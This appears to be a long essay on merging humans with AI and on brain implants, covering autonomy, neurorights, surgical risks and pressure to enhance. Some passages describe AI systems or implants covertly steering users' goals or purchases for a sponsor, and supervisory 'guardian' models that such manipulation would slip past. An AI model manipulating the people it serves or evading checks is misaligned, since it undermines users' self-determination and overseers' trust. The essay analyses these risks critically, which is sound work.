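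The argument that people must merge with AI systems to stay in charge of them has a problem. If less capable people can keep authority over a more capable system, they do not need to merge with it, and if they cannot, it is unclear why attaching them to it would help. A closer link could still make supervision easier by letting people state their aims more precisely, but only if it did not make them less willing to object.

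For the human part to have real authority, the person's goals would have to be her own, rather than ones the system had led her to adopt without her noticing. She would also need a way to judge the results. If she asks for a healthier city but cannot tell whether she is getting one, she is only expressing a wish. Since she cannot check everything, she would need independent help, perhaps from other people and from AI systems built by other companies, which are less likely to share the first system's mistakes.

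The AI system would have to wait for the person on important decisions, even when a competitor's system did not. One person can't ensure this alone because waiting costs money, so it would probably take laws or agreements that also bind competitors. People might accept a day's delay before an irreversible decision but none before a routine one.

Finally, she would have to be able to disconnect. Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part of an extended mind lowers a person's competence just as losing part of the brain would. The better the partnership works, the harder it is to leave, and someone who cannot function without the system is in a poor position to refuse its advice. Regular periods of unaided work would preserve some skills and show which had been lost. An employer could also record every case in which she overruled the AI and check later whether she had been right.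 If she never overruled it, or the outcomes were no better when she did, her approval would be a formality.

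## Control over one's own mind

A person who supervises an AI system needs her own judgment to know when to object. An enhancement inside her brain could alter that judgment without her noticing, or give her more control over her life than she has ever had. It could do both, because autonomy has several parts and a device can strengthen one while weakening another.

### The parts of autonomy

Researchers use the word "autonomy" in several senses. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, points out that a patient may take it to mean independence when the interviewer means self-determination. Four questions help to keep the senses apart:

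- Does the person form her own desires?
- Can she act on them?
- Does she recognize what she does as her own act?
- Can she keep her thoughts private?

Richter discusses a good person brainwashed into doing harm. She plans and carries out the act, and may regard it as hers, but the desire behind it came from someone else. Deep brain stimulation can have nearly the reverse effect. Electrodes in the brain send pulses that can ease the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Patients can then move as they want to, yet some have said "I feel like a robot" or "I feel like an electric doll".

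The table gives other ways in which a device could help with one part of autonomy and harm another.

| Device | What it could improve | What it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that warns of epileptic seizures | Acting on one's desires, because the user can plan her day | Privacy, because it records her brain continuously |
| Robotic arm that predicts the user's next movement | Acting on one's desires, because the arm responds faster | Recognizing the act as one's own, if the arm moves too early |
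| Stimulator that reduces anxiety | Acting on one's desires, because fear no longer gets in the way | Forming one's own desires, if it also removes caution |
| Headband that detects wandering attention | Acting on one's desires, because the user keeps to her plans | Privacy, if her employer sees the results |

Richter argues that people can safely hand some decisions to a device. A stimulator can choose when to send a pulse, which Richter calls operational autonomy, and can even choose among strategies. The patient keeps moral autonomy, which makes her responsible for her actions. This division works well for a device that suppresses tremor but less well for one that regulates mood, because mood affects which reasons seem important, and moral judgment depends on those reasons.

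### Changing a mood before the user notices

Suppose a closed-loop device estimates its user's anxiety on a scale from 0 to 100 and stimulates her brain whenever the figure passes 40. She is about to sign a lease with a bad clause. Her anxiety starts to rise, and within a second the device lowers it, before she feels uneasy. Nobody forces her to sign, but she never feels the unease that might have made her reread the page.

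If needless anxiety had kept her from signing anything, she may have bought the device for this purpose. Whether it increases her control depends on who chose the threshold of 40 and whether she can find out when the device acted and change the setting.

People don't always recognize when brain stimulation has caused their mood, and can explain the resulting despair as their own view of their lives. Slides by the ethicist Frederic Gilbert describe a Parkinson's patient who began to cry during deep brain stimulation and said she no longer wanted to live. When asked why, she talked about her life, saying she was tired and everything was useless. The depression disappeared less than 90 seconds after the stimulation stopped, and she was soon laughing and joking with the examiner. This is a single case, and the device was not closed-loop.

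Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) describe two closed-loop consumer products, sleep headbands that monitor the brain's electrical activity and respond with sound. The headbands are far less powerful than an implant, and users want their help sleeping. The researchers worry more about future systems that combine implants with AI models trained on large collections of brain recordings. Such a system could act within milliseconds, and if it mistook excitement for fear, the user would see no sign of the mistake.

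Even an honest designer has to turn a wish such as "make me less anxious" into something a machine can measure. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, describes a controller designed to reduce reported distress. It might relieve the distress or make the user less inclined to report it. Fekete, who works for a neurotechnology company, adds that a firm may prefer a treatment that keeps customers coming back over one that leaves them satisfied and able to stop.

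Deliberate steering for profit would be harder to detect. Erler and Müller mention that a company could program an AI adviser to favor its own interests or those of its business partners, and the same could happen with a brain implant. Suppose an implant raised the chance that its user chose a sponsor's product from 50 to 52 percent. Even if she knew that her natural rate was 50 percent, she would need records of about 4,900 choices to have a good chance of detecting the change. At one choice a day, that would take more than 13 years. The sponsor would gain 20,000 sales for every million choices that implant users made. An outside auditor with data from many users could find the bias much sooner.

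### When the treatment changes the judge

The usual test of a treatment, whether the patient is glad she had it, is unreliable when the treatment causes value drift. Fekete imagines someone who seeks relief from distress and becomes indifferent to things she once loved, but feels perfectly content. Her contentment is an effect of the treatment, so it is not independent evidence that the treatment was good for her.

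Letting the earlier self decide would rule out changes that people deliberately seek. A person who takes up a religion or has a child may also end up with values she could not have predicted. Fekete concludes that neither self should automatically take priority, and that a person's present refusal should always be enough to stop the treatment.

Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, distinguish the authenticity of a person's traits from the authenticity of her values, and they assess authenticity over time. On an account like theirs, a shy man who has always wanted to be sociable could become outgoing through stimulation and still be true to himself. If he had valued solitude all his life and stopped valuing it a week after surgery, there would be more reason to worry. A clinic could make this easier to judge by asking patients before surgery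 which attachments and convictions they most want to keep, then asking again later with the device on and with it off, and comparing the answers.

### Sharing an act with a decoder

The brain begins preparing a movement before the person is aware of deciding to make it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a future robotic arm that detects this preparation as well as the conscious intention. Using the early signals would make the arm faster and smoother, but the arm could also move before the user had decided to move it, for example by reaching for a glass she was only thinking of picking up.

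If the arm then hit someone, it would be hard to say who was responsible. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* describes a German survey in which respondents strongly supported holding users responsible for what they do through a brain–computer interface. Users apparently tend to deny responsibility, at least when an action fails or causes harm. That may be self-serving, but they may also be accurately reporting that they never intended the action.

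A recording would not necessarily settle the matter. Erler and Müller point out that a harmful command might come from the user's own brain and still arise from an automatic thought that she could hardly control. People often imagine saying something rude and then keep quiet, and the law does not punish them for the thought. Designers could require a separate confirmation signal before any risky action, so that a passing impulse would not trigger it. This would slow the device, which matters little when sending a message but could matter a great deal when catching a falling child.

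### What brain data can reveal

No existing system can read whatever a person is thinking. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a language decoder that had to be trained on hours of brain scans from a cooperative volunteer, and even then it produced paraphrases rather than exact words. Consumer headsets, which read signals through the scalp, give only rough estimates of states such as stress and focus, and muscle movements easily disrupt the signals.

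Present limits on what software can infer from brain recordings offer less protection than they seem to, because companies can keep the recordings. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino, 2024) compares them to tissue samples that hospitals stored before anyone could identify a person from them. Later methods made identification possible, although the donors had never agreed to it. Similarly, a customer who shares a recording today cannot know what software will be able to infer from it in ten years.

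Inaccurate readings can also do harm. Suppose an employer uses a headband to screen 1,000 workers for depression. If 50 of them have it and the headband is right 80 percent of the time, it would correctly flag 40 workers and wrongly flag 190. Even a reliable measure of attention could mislead. Erler and Müller note that it may not show whether someone is concentrating on her work or her phone.

Advertisers could use such data to target their ads. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues cite a study in which third-party data made online profiling up to 123 percent more effective at identifying the intended audience. They expect brain data to improve targeting further. That is plausible but unproven, and a shopper's past purchases may predict her next one better than a noisy brain recording would.

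### Does deep brain stimulation change people?

Deep brain stimulation provides the longest record of what happens when a device alters a person's brain activity for years. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) reports that some Parkinson's patients became hypersexual after treatment and others became apathetic. Researchers disagree about how often such changes occur, whether the stimulation causes them, and whether they amount to a change of identity.

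Gilbert and colleagues looked for the evidence behind the many philosophical papers on the subject. *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that 21 of the 64 papers with data identified personality changes, and that Gilbert's group judged only 8 of those to provide significant evidence. The ethical debate had gone well beyond what the data supported. However, these counts of papers do not show what share of patients change, and a study that did not assess personality could not have found a change.

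The imbalance has persisted. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, covers 77 publications from the previous ten years. Of these, 65 were commentaries, literature reviews and similar texts, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 were original articles with quantitative data.

In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) reply that the trials Gilbert's group calls for may not be able to show whether stimulation directly causes personality change. A woman who can walk easily again after years of illness may become bolder because her life has improved, or because her doctors have lowered her dose of a drug that affects mood. Switching the device off and on can identify a rapid effect, like the despair that vanished within 90 seconds, but not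 one that builds up over months.

The patient and her family may care less about the cause than about the change itself, but the cause matters a great deal for enhancement. If most of the changes come from relief from illness, a healthy user would probably not experience them, because she has no illness to recover from. Changes caused directly by stimulation could still affect her.

### The implant that became part of its user

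A device can change how people see themselves just by giving them information. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen people in the first human trial of an implant that predicted epileptic seizures. The implant recorded brain activity without stimulating the brain, and sent warnings to a handheld unit so that the user could take medicine or get somewhere safe.

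Four of the six felt more confident or more in control. One said he could now "push on" and do what he wanted, such as playing cricket. Another ignored the warnings. One woman, who had never thought of herself as epileptic, became depressed. The constant beeping and red lights made her feel sick all the time, and she felt she had no control over what she was going to do. Another said of the device, "it became me", and that nothing could stop her. Gilbert and colleagues treat the latter remark as a possible sign that she overestimated her abilities.

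By one count, only two of the six people interviewed reported a changed sense of self. *Narrative Devices* suggests that this count relies on too narrow a view of identity and of how information can affect it. The interviews show that the same device can increase one person's sense of control and destroy another's, but six are too few to show how common such reactions are.

The trial's best-known participant is Rita Leggett, an Australian diagnosed with severe epilepsy at age three. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* reports that before the implant she could not go to the supermarket alone. "We became one," she said of the device in The New Yorker profile *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* The sixth patient described it similarly and may be the same person.

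NeuroVista, which made the implant, ran out of money in 2013, after she had lived with it for three years. Nobody would be able to help if the battery died, a lead broke or the site became infected, so the device had to come out. The people around her were sympathetic and let her keep it as long as they could, but the company dismissed her objections, according to the Star-Telegram. She felt as if she had left part of herself behind.

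Leggett lost abilities as well as a feeling when the implant was removed. She could no longer plan a trip around its warnings, so she had less power to act on her own desires. *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* (Cassinadri and Ienca, 2024) analyzes the case under the extended mind thesis and under the rival view that the mind is entirely inside the head. In a BMJ blog post on the article, Cassinadri and Ienca conclude that the removal violated her psychological continuity under both views. They argue that sponsors and researchers have a duty to maintain devices that support a person's mind.

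A bankrupt company cannot carry out that duty. Trial sponsors could set money aside before the first operation, or give another firm the designs and the right to take over. Some implants would still be dangerous to keep. For these cases, *Consent in flux* proposes that an ethics committee first ask whether the participant depends on the device or identifies with it. If so, the committee would weigh the medical risk of keeping it against the harm of removing it. Consent signed before the operation is weak support for a forced removal, because the participant did not yet know what she would be losing.

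*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech*, published in October 2025, asks whether manufacturers should keep intellectual property rights over a device that has become part of someone's body. It calls for a halt to nonmedical implants until researchers properly understand how the implants affect the mind.

### Neurorights and the case for existing rights

Supporters of "neurorights" want the law to protect the mind and brain explicitly. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed an influential list in 2017, and Moreira and Vilaça (2026), in *Neurorights*, set out its four parts:

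- **Cognitive liberty** is the freedom to control one's own mental processes, including by using or refusing neurotechnology.
- **Mental privacy** is protection against others collecting, inferring or exploiting information about one's mental states.
- **Mental integrity** is protection against outside interference that harms or improperly alters one's mind.
- **Psychological continuity** is protection of one's identity against profound technological interference.

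The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, has promoted a wider set of rights. *Cognitive frontiers* lists proposals that include rights to agency, fair access to mental enhancement and protection from algorithmic bias.

These rights can conflict. A woman who wants stimulation to change her personality is exercising cognitive liberty, but a doctor might refuse in order to protect her psychological continuity. One solution is to let her waive this protection, as patients waive their protection against being cut when they consent to surgery. But her earlier self would be the one waiving it, and Fekete's problem would return if her later self approved of something the earlier one would have hated.

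Critics doubt new rights are necessary. The law in many places already protects privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity, and courts could apply those protections to brain devices. New rights might overlap with existing ones and create uncertainty, and vague ones could restrict useful research. Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, reports that Yuste calls some of the criticism "poorly informed".

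In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had helped bring about the amendment, later took the American company Emotiv to court over its Insight headset, which records the brain's electrical activity. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues explain that he could not use the headset properly without accepting terms that gave the company a perpetual, irrevocable license over his recordings. He could not export them without a paid account, and Emotiv kept brain data for research even after a customer closed an account. Emotiv replied that he had given explicit consent, that users could withdraw it, and that its research data were anonymous.

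In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered Emotiv to erase a customer's brain data. It held that research requires specific consent, which a company cannot assume from a customer's agreement to its terms. The ruling did not settle whether brain data are a special category of sensitive data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues think the court could have reached the same result by interpreting Chile's existing data law. Their view gives some support to critics of new rights.

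The case also concerned a device that only reads brain activity. A device that changed moods would be harder for a court to deal with, because the plaintiff might need to prove that a decision she remembered making freely was not really hers. Zhukoff (2026) reports in *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* that the bill to put the amendment into practice has stalled. Zhukoff suggests that such an amendment can serve as a state's claim to defend its people's minds against foreign technology, and warns that a government could use the same claim to justify controlling those minds itself.

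Narrower laws may be more useful than a broad new right because they specify what police and courts may not do. Moreira and Vilaça describe proposals in Argentina's national legislature that would require a judge's authorization and the person's informed consent before anyone used neurotechnology as evidence.

### Data laws and UNESCO's recommendation

Some American states have extended their privacy laws to cover neural data. California classifies it as sensitive personal information, and Colorado made a similar change in 2024. Bhattacharjee and colleagues object that treating all neural data alike could hold back research, since a crude recording may reveal no more than other data the law already covers.

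Privacy laws also don't cover most of what a closed-loop device could do. The anxiety device could steer its user without sending data to anyone, so it would not break rules on data sharing. Moreira and Vilaça find the same gap in Brazil, whose data law mainly governs how organizations process information and does not directly regulate interventions on the mind.

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes its principle of freedom of thought as ensuring that people keep control over their minds and bodies. The recommendation also urges governments to write national rules on mental privacy and draws attention to products that can influence behavior or create dependency, according to CADE Project's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*.

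UNESCO's recommendation covers the manipulation of users as well as their data. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes that it is not legally binding, so its enforcement is weak. A user manipulated by a company could sue under it only if her own country had turned it into law.

### A duty of loyalty for AI in the brain

Doctors and lawyers owe their clients special duties because the clients reveal intimate facts and cannot easily check the work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose similar fiduciary duties for AI that interprets or acts on brain signals. The system would have to put the user's interests ahead of the company's, be careful about long-term effects, and keep the user's brain data confidential.

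They want engineers to build these duties into the technology by adding a "guardian" model that supervises the main one. With the robotic arm, the guardian would let the system use early brain signals to make the arm more responsive once the user had decided to move, but never to start the movement. It would also regularly compare the system's predictions with what the user then consciously did, and recalibrate the system when the two differed.

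That comparison could catch an accidental error but would be a poor defense against manipulation. If the system predicts that a user will buy something and then nudges her into buying it, the prediction matches her behavior and the guardian finds nothing wrong. A better test would be to switch off the stimulation at random times and see whether her choices change. Even this could miss slow changes in the brain that last after the device is off.

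The company that profits from the device would probably also build its guardian. Outside auditors and courts would need to be able to examine both models, much as a court can examine a lawyer's conduct. The duty of care is also difficult because someone must decide what is good for the user. A system that overrode her wish to stay up late because sleep was healthier would protect her health at the expense of her freedom.

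### When protection limits autonomy

Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to change one's mind with technology, so a ban on enhancement can violate it too. Someone who constantly abandons her plans because she cannot concentrate has limited power to act on her desires. Banning a safe device that would help her leaves her less autonomous. Medical advice meant to protect patients can have the same effect. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that clinics may decline to implant patients who already struggle with how their illness affects their self-image. That might have spared the woman who became depressed, but it could also exclude people who would benefit as much as Leggett did.

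Fekete argues that governments should regulate conduct and leave adults free to choose their own mental lives. A regulator could punish a company that hid side effects or an employer who made a device compulsory, but it should not decide how calm or ambitious a person may be. Like the advocates of merging with AI, he argues that people may have to enhance their own abilities to keep the freedom to decide what AI is for. On this view, a person who does not enhance herself may gradually lose control over her life even if nobody interferes with her brain.

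*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* considers people who would go much further by merging with machines, sharing all their brain data and letting a device make decisions for them. Respect for free choice is a reason to let them, as long as they harm nobody else. But their brain data may also reveal things about a spouse or colleague, and they may still vote, drive and look after children while a machine makes their decisions.

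The case for letting adults choose is stronger when they can undo the change. Someone who tries a mood device for a month can turn it off, wait for its effects to fade, and decide whether she wants it back. Her judgment then is not perfectly independent, but it is better evidence than her satisfaction while the device is running. A permanent change doesn't allow this comparison, so it needs stronger evidence from other people before she agrees to it.

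## Surgical harm, device failure and unauthorized access

The physical risks of a brain stimulator begin with the operation to implant it and last as long as it stays in the head. A user can turn it off in a second, but removing it requires surgery. Nobody has measured these risks in healthy people seeking enhancement, so the evidence comes from patients, mostly people with paralysis, Parkinson's disease or epilepsy.

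### Bleeding and infection

A surgeon places electrodes inside the brain by opening the skull and pushing them through tissue full of small blood vessels. An electrode can tear a vessel, and bacteria can enter through the wound or spread later along a wire.

*Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate Neural Interface* (Rubin, Ajiboye and colleagues, 2023) reports on the longest-running trial of an implanted brain–computer interface, which records from the cortex of paralyzed people. It compares the interface with stimulators that doctors already use. *Complications After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Jung, Chang and colleagues, 2022) reviews 21 years of operations by one surgeon in Seoul.

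| Implant | People and follow-up | Infection | Bleeding in or around the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | 14 people, 33 person-years | One, in the skin | One small bleed |
| Deep brain stimulation, Seoul | 426 people, about 2,800 person-years | 2.8 percent | 2.3 percent |
| Deep brain stimulation for tremor, pooled studies | 1,714 people | 3.4 percent | 2.4 percent |
| Responsive stimulator for epilepsy | 230 people, nine-year trial | 12.1 percent | 2.7 percent |

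The 14 BrainGate participants had 68 problems related to the device, six of them serious. About half were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or the connector that passes through the scalp. Nobody died or became permanently more disabled because of the device, and no safety problem forced its removal. But 14 people are too few to reveal uncommon harms. Even if each had faced a 19 percent risk of a brain infection, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance that none of them got one.

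The Seoul patients give a better idea of the rare, serious complications. Ten bled into the brain. Four of the ten had no symptoms, but three needed treatment to drain or remove the blood, and one of those three died of pneumonia a month later. Another patient died of an abnormal heart rhythm under anesthesia. The twelve infections appeared an average of about two years after the most recent operation, and four of them followed a battery change.

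Each operation to upgrade an implant brings a new risk of infection. *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a review, cites a study of 1,087 patients in which 5 percent developed an infection after the first implantation and 2 percent after later surgery. At those rates, someone who had one implant and four upgrades would have about a 12 percent chance of at least one infection.

Some devices avoid pushing electrodes into brain tissue. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) describes a trial that placed electrodes inside a vein in the brain. None of the four recipients had a blocked vein after a year, but they had to take drugs that reduce clotting. Electrodes laid on the brain's surface damage less tissue than those pushed into it, but *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* puts their risk of infection at 1 to 3 percent and of bleeding that causes symptoms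 at up to 4 percent.

### Dead neurons, scars and lost signals

In *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) measure electrode damage with a "butcher number", the number of neurons destroyed for each one recorded. They estimate it at about 190 to 290 for the rigid arrays used in BrainGate and similar trials. One 96-electrode array recorded about 80 neurons and destroyed about 23,000, which is only about one in 700,000 of the neurons in the cortex. The paralyzed volunteers in these trials showed no obvious loss from such damage.

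The proposals to link distant brain areas would need far more electrodes. If 290 neurons died for each one recorded, recording a million would destroy 290 million, or nearly 2 percent of the neurons in the cortex. Flexible threads inserted with a fine needle kill far fewer, an estimated 1.5 to 8 per neuron recorded in animals. All these figures are based on the size of the hole, not on counts of dead cells. *Insertional effect following electrode implantation* reports that autopsies of people with deep brain stimulators did not find prominent neuron loss, so the true damage may be smaller.

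The autopsies did find scars. The brain walls off an electrode with a sheath of fibrous tissue, which was between 0.025 and more than 0.15 millimeters thick around these stimulators. An electrode has a range of about a tenth of a millimeter, so a thick enough sheath can put living neurons out of reach. *Neuropathological effects of chronically implanted, intracortical microelectrodes in a tetraplegic patient* describes a man who had arrays in his cortex for seven months before he died. His brain showed substantial tissue damage, and the recordings were worse where the damage was greater.

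Even so, signals can last for years. Hahn, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants*, followed 20 arrays for an average of 2.8 years and a maximum of 7.6. The share of electrodes that picked up spikes fell only from 41 to 34 percent. But three arrays lost much of their signal within the first year, one of them after a caregiver accidentally knocked the connector on a participant's head against her headboard.

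Implanted parts also wear out. *Quantifying physical degradation alongside recording and stimulation performance of 980 intracortical microelectrodes* (Bjånes, Kellis and colleagues, 2025) reports damage to the coatings, insulation and tips of electrodes that had been in three people for between 2.6 and 5.8 years. Deep brain stimulators have longer wires that bend with the neck. *Managing Lead Fractures in Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders* reports that wires broke in about 5 percent of one hospital's patients over ten years. *Fatigue fracture of a DBS extension cable* (Al Banna, Lalgudi Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) describes a cable that failed from wear after twenty years.

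### Neuralink's retracted threads

Neuralink's implant sits in the skull and sends flexible threads into the cortex, which moves slightly as a person breathes or turns their head. In the weeks after Noland Arbaugh's surgery in January 2024, some of the threads slid out of his brain. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) shows his best daily cursor-control speed falling from about 8 bits per second to about 2. Engineers then made the software respond to the combined activity of many neurons, improved how it turned signals into cursor movements, and redesigned the interface. His speed returned to about 8, although the threads did not go back in.

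Neuralink changed the surgery for its second patient. Its *PRIME Study Progress Update* on the second participant says that surgeons reduced the brain's movement during the operation and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface, and that no threads had retracted a month later. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, Musk estimated that about 400 of the 1,024 electrodes were providing signals. That 39 percent is close to the 41 percent that BrainGate's arrays achieved at the start. Even when a thread stays in place, its electrodes may have no active neuron close enough to record.

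Reuters' *Musk's Neuralink says second trial implant went well, no thread retraction issue* (2024) reports that Neuralink already knew about thread retraction from its animal trials. The company has since reported no serious device-related adverse events. By the usual definitions, a serious event injures the patient or needs treatment to prevent injury, so an implant can lose most of its connections without causing one.

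### Seizures and removal

Stimulating the cortex with too strong a current can make large groups of neurons fire together and set off a seizure. The best long-term evidence on stimulation of the human cortex comes from five people with spinal cord injuries, who received it to restore a sense of touch. UPMC (2026), the medical center whose scientists helped run the study, reports 168 million pulses over a combined 27 years without a serious adverse event. Xing and colleagues add that on 53 occasions a participant felt a sensation that continued after the pulses stopped, once for more than nine minutes. None was painful.

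The current was on for 623 hours, about a quarter of one percent of the time the implants were in place. An enhancement that worked all day would deliver current for far longer, and the study does not show whether that would be safe.

Three BrainGate participants had seizures, although their implants only recorded brain activity. Two, both with earlier brain injuries, had them four days after surgery. The third had a prolonged seizure more than 18 months after his operation. Doctors never found the cause, and the seizure activity was mainly in a different part of the brain from the array. He recovered and returned to the research.

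Removing an implant carries its own risks, and implantation may not be fully reversible even when the operation goes well. Surgeons removed five participants' BrainGate arrays at the end of their time in the trial, three of them without complications. In another case, a piece of tissue about 5 millimeters across and 1 millimeter thick came out with the array, including some of the brain's surface. The woman had no symptoms and went home the next day. In the remaining case, the brain's lining had stuck so firmly that the surgeon judged it unsafe to remove two fine wires completely.

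Long-term figures can also mislead because people drop out. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) points out that of the 38 people who received the PRIMA retinal implant, researchers could assess only 27 for safety after three years. The other 11 may be fine, but researchers can't assume so.

### When the maker stops supporting an implant

Argus II, the retinal implant that preceded PRIMA, shows how a device can fail its users for business reasons. It had 60 electrodes on the retina and a camera mounted on glasses. The California company Second Sight sold it for about $150,000, and more than 350 people received one. The company stopped making it in 2019 to focus on a brain implant, then nearly ran out of money in 2020 and laid off most of its staff.

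IEEE Spectrum reported in 2022 that users could no longer count on repairs or replacement parts. Some kept their glasses working with spares. One man's doctors wanted to give him an MRI scan but could not get the information they needed about his implant from the company. A user whose equipment broke could permanently lose her artificial sight while the hardware remained in her eye.

Rita Leggett's implant had to be removed when its maker went out of business, while Argus II users kept theirs without support. A regulator could address both problems by requiring companies to fund long-term support as a condition of approval, with money that creditors cannot claim. The United States does not require companies to promise lifetime support for approved implants.

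The cost of supporting each user would depend mainly on how many people have the device. Suppose a small team that maintains software, answers doctors' questions and makes spare parts costs $2 million a year. With 350 users, that is about $5,700 each per year, or $114,000 over 20 years, which is three-quarters of the price of an Argus II. With 35,000 users, it would be $57 each per year. Early users are the most likely to be abandoned and the most expensive to protect, so a levy on the whole industry might work better than a separate fund for each firm.

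Common standards would also help. Pacemaker wires have standard connectors, so a surgeon can often attach another company's unit to the wires already in a patient's heart. Most neural implants are too new and too different for such standards. A company could instead deposit its designs and software with a third party, which would release them if the company closed.

### Protection from outsiders

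An abandoned device also stops receiving security updates. This is a risk because a wireless stimulator accepts instructions from outside the body. Doctors use these instructions to adjust treatment, but an outsider who could send them might cause pain, bring back a patient's tremor, alter her mood or switch the device off. An outsider might also read private recordings. The lawful provider has similar power, but the user knows who the provider is and can sue.

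Security researchers raised the problem of unauthorized access well before consumer implants were in prospect. Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno argued in *Neurosecurity* (2009) that designers should build in protection from the start. Pycroft and colleagues named the danger in *Brainjacking* (2016) and concluded that an attack on a deep brain stimulator was possible in principle but that none was known to have happened.

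There is no publicly confirmed case of an outsider taking control of someone's brain implant. This is somewhat reassuring because well over 100,000 people have had deep brain stimulation, but many of their devices accept new settings only from equipment held close to the body. Implants that connect to phones and the Internet would be easier to reach. An attack might also go unrecognized, since a sudden low mood or a returning tremor could look like illness.

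Some people would probably try to hurt users by hacking their implants. In 2008 vandals posted flashing images on an epilepsy charity's web forum, and some readers suffered headaches or seizures. Pacemakers have already had security flaws that hackers could exploit. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a software fix for about 465,000 of them after researchers found such flaws, though it knew of no patient who had been harmed as a result. Since 2023, US law has required companies that apply to sell a connected medical device to show how they will find and fix security flaws.

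Strict access controls can also harm patients, because an emergency doctor may need to turn off an unconscious patient's stimulator when the patient's usual clinic is closed. One compromise is to let anyone at the bedside switch the device off but allow only approved equipment to change its settings. Engineers can also build a current limit into the device's circuit, so that faulty or malicious software cannot exceed it.

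### The same risk for a patient and a healthy person

As Bostrom objected, surgery that makes sense for a paralyzed patient may not make sense for a healthy user. The table gives a rough, invented example of this, measured in years of full health. Both people are expected to live another 40 years and face risks loosely based on the Seoul figures. A lasting disability reduces the value of each remaining year by 30 percent, and an infection takes away about ten weeks. The device has a 70 percent chance of working, and lasts five years if it does. It adds a tenth to the value of each year for the patient, who can communicate and work again, and a hundredth for the healthy user, who has less typing to do.

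| | Paralyzed patient | Healthy user |
|---|---|---|
| Death (0.5 percent × 40 years) | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Lasting disability (0.5 percent × 12 years) | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Infection (3 percent × 0.2 years) | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Expected benefit | +0.35 | +0.035 |
| Balance | +0.08 | −0.23 |

The loss is the same for both because a paralyzed person's life is worth no less than a healthy person's. On average, the patient gains slightly, while the healthy user loses nearly three months of healthy life. To break even, the healthy user would need either a benefit about three-quarters as large as the patient's or an operation nearly eight times safer.

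Brain surgery may be too risky for a healthy person seeking enhancement. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* notes that the bleeding rates come largely from people with Parkinson's disease, who tend to be older and have less healthy blood vessels. A healthy 30-year-old would probably have a lower risk of bleeding, but surgeons have no comparable record of operating on such people.

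Defenders of enhancement reply that adults may take risks for goals other than health. People climb mountains and have cosmetic surgery, and surgeons remove kidneys from healthy donors, of whom roughly one to three in 10,000 die. Patients have such goals too. Arbaugh told Vance he wanted to play video games again and help advance science, and he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. BrainGate tells its volunteers to expect no personal benefit. When doctors considered removing the array from the man who had the prolonged seizure, his family said he found fulfillment in the research and would be sad to lose his place in it.

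The reply is right that only the mathematician can decide how much a better memory is worth to her. If it made each year of her life worth a tenth more to her, her figures in the table would be similar to the patient's. She might also count the benefit of her discoveries to other people, as a kidney donor counts the benefit to the recipient. But the donor knows that transplants usually work, and the donor's risk of death is at most one-fifteenth of the risk in the table. The mathematician would be accepting brain surgery for an improvement that no implant has yet produced in a healthy person. Respect for her choice is a good reason to let her volunteer for a small, closely monitored trial, but a company would need evidence of the benefit before it could fairly sell her the operation.

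## Pressure to enhance, inequality and choices made for children

A mathematician who volunteers for a brain implant may be making a free choice. Other people might accept one because a commander ordered it, because their rivals already had one, or because everyone around them expected it. A legal right to refuse protects people from orders but protects them much less from competition and social expectations.

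### Orders, competition and changed norms

Armed forces have given tired pilots stimulants since the Second World War. The US Air Force used dextroamphetamine, known as "go pills", and asked pilots to sign a consent form. The form let commanders bar pilots who refused the drug from a mission, so refusing could harm a career. There is a serious argument for the policy, since a pilot who falls asleep endangers other people. But that argument is strongest for a pill that wears off within a day, because an implant would stay in a soldier's head after he left the army, when no mission required it.

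Civilian employers may not need to order their staff to use enhancements. Bostrom and Sandberg mention the suggestion that many people would prefer airlines and hospitals whose staff take drugs to stay alert. If so, a hospital could hire doctors who already take them. A South Korean newspaper column, Hankyoreh's *서울대 졸업장보다 뇌 속 ‘칩’ 등급 본다?* (2026), imagines a job interview in Seoul in 2050. The interviewer ignores the applicant's mathematics degree from Seoul National University and asks what grade of brain chip he plans to get over the next three years. He can refuse to get one, but he probably won't get the job. In Fekete's terms, his choice is voluntary in law but "expensive in practice".

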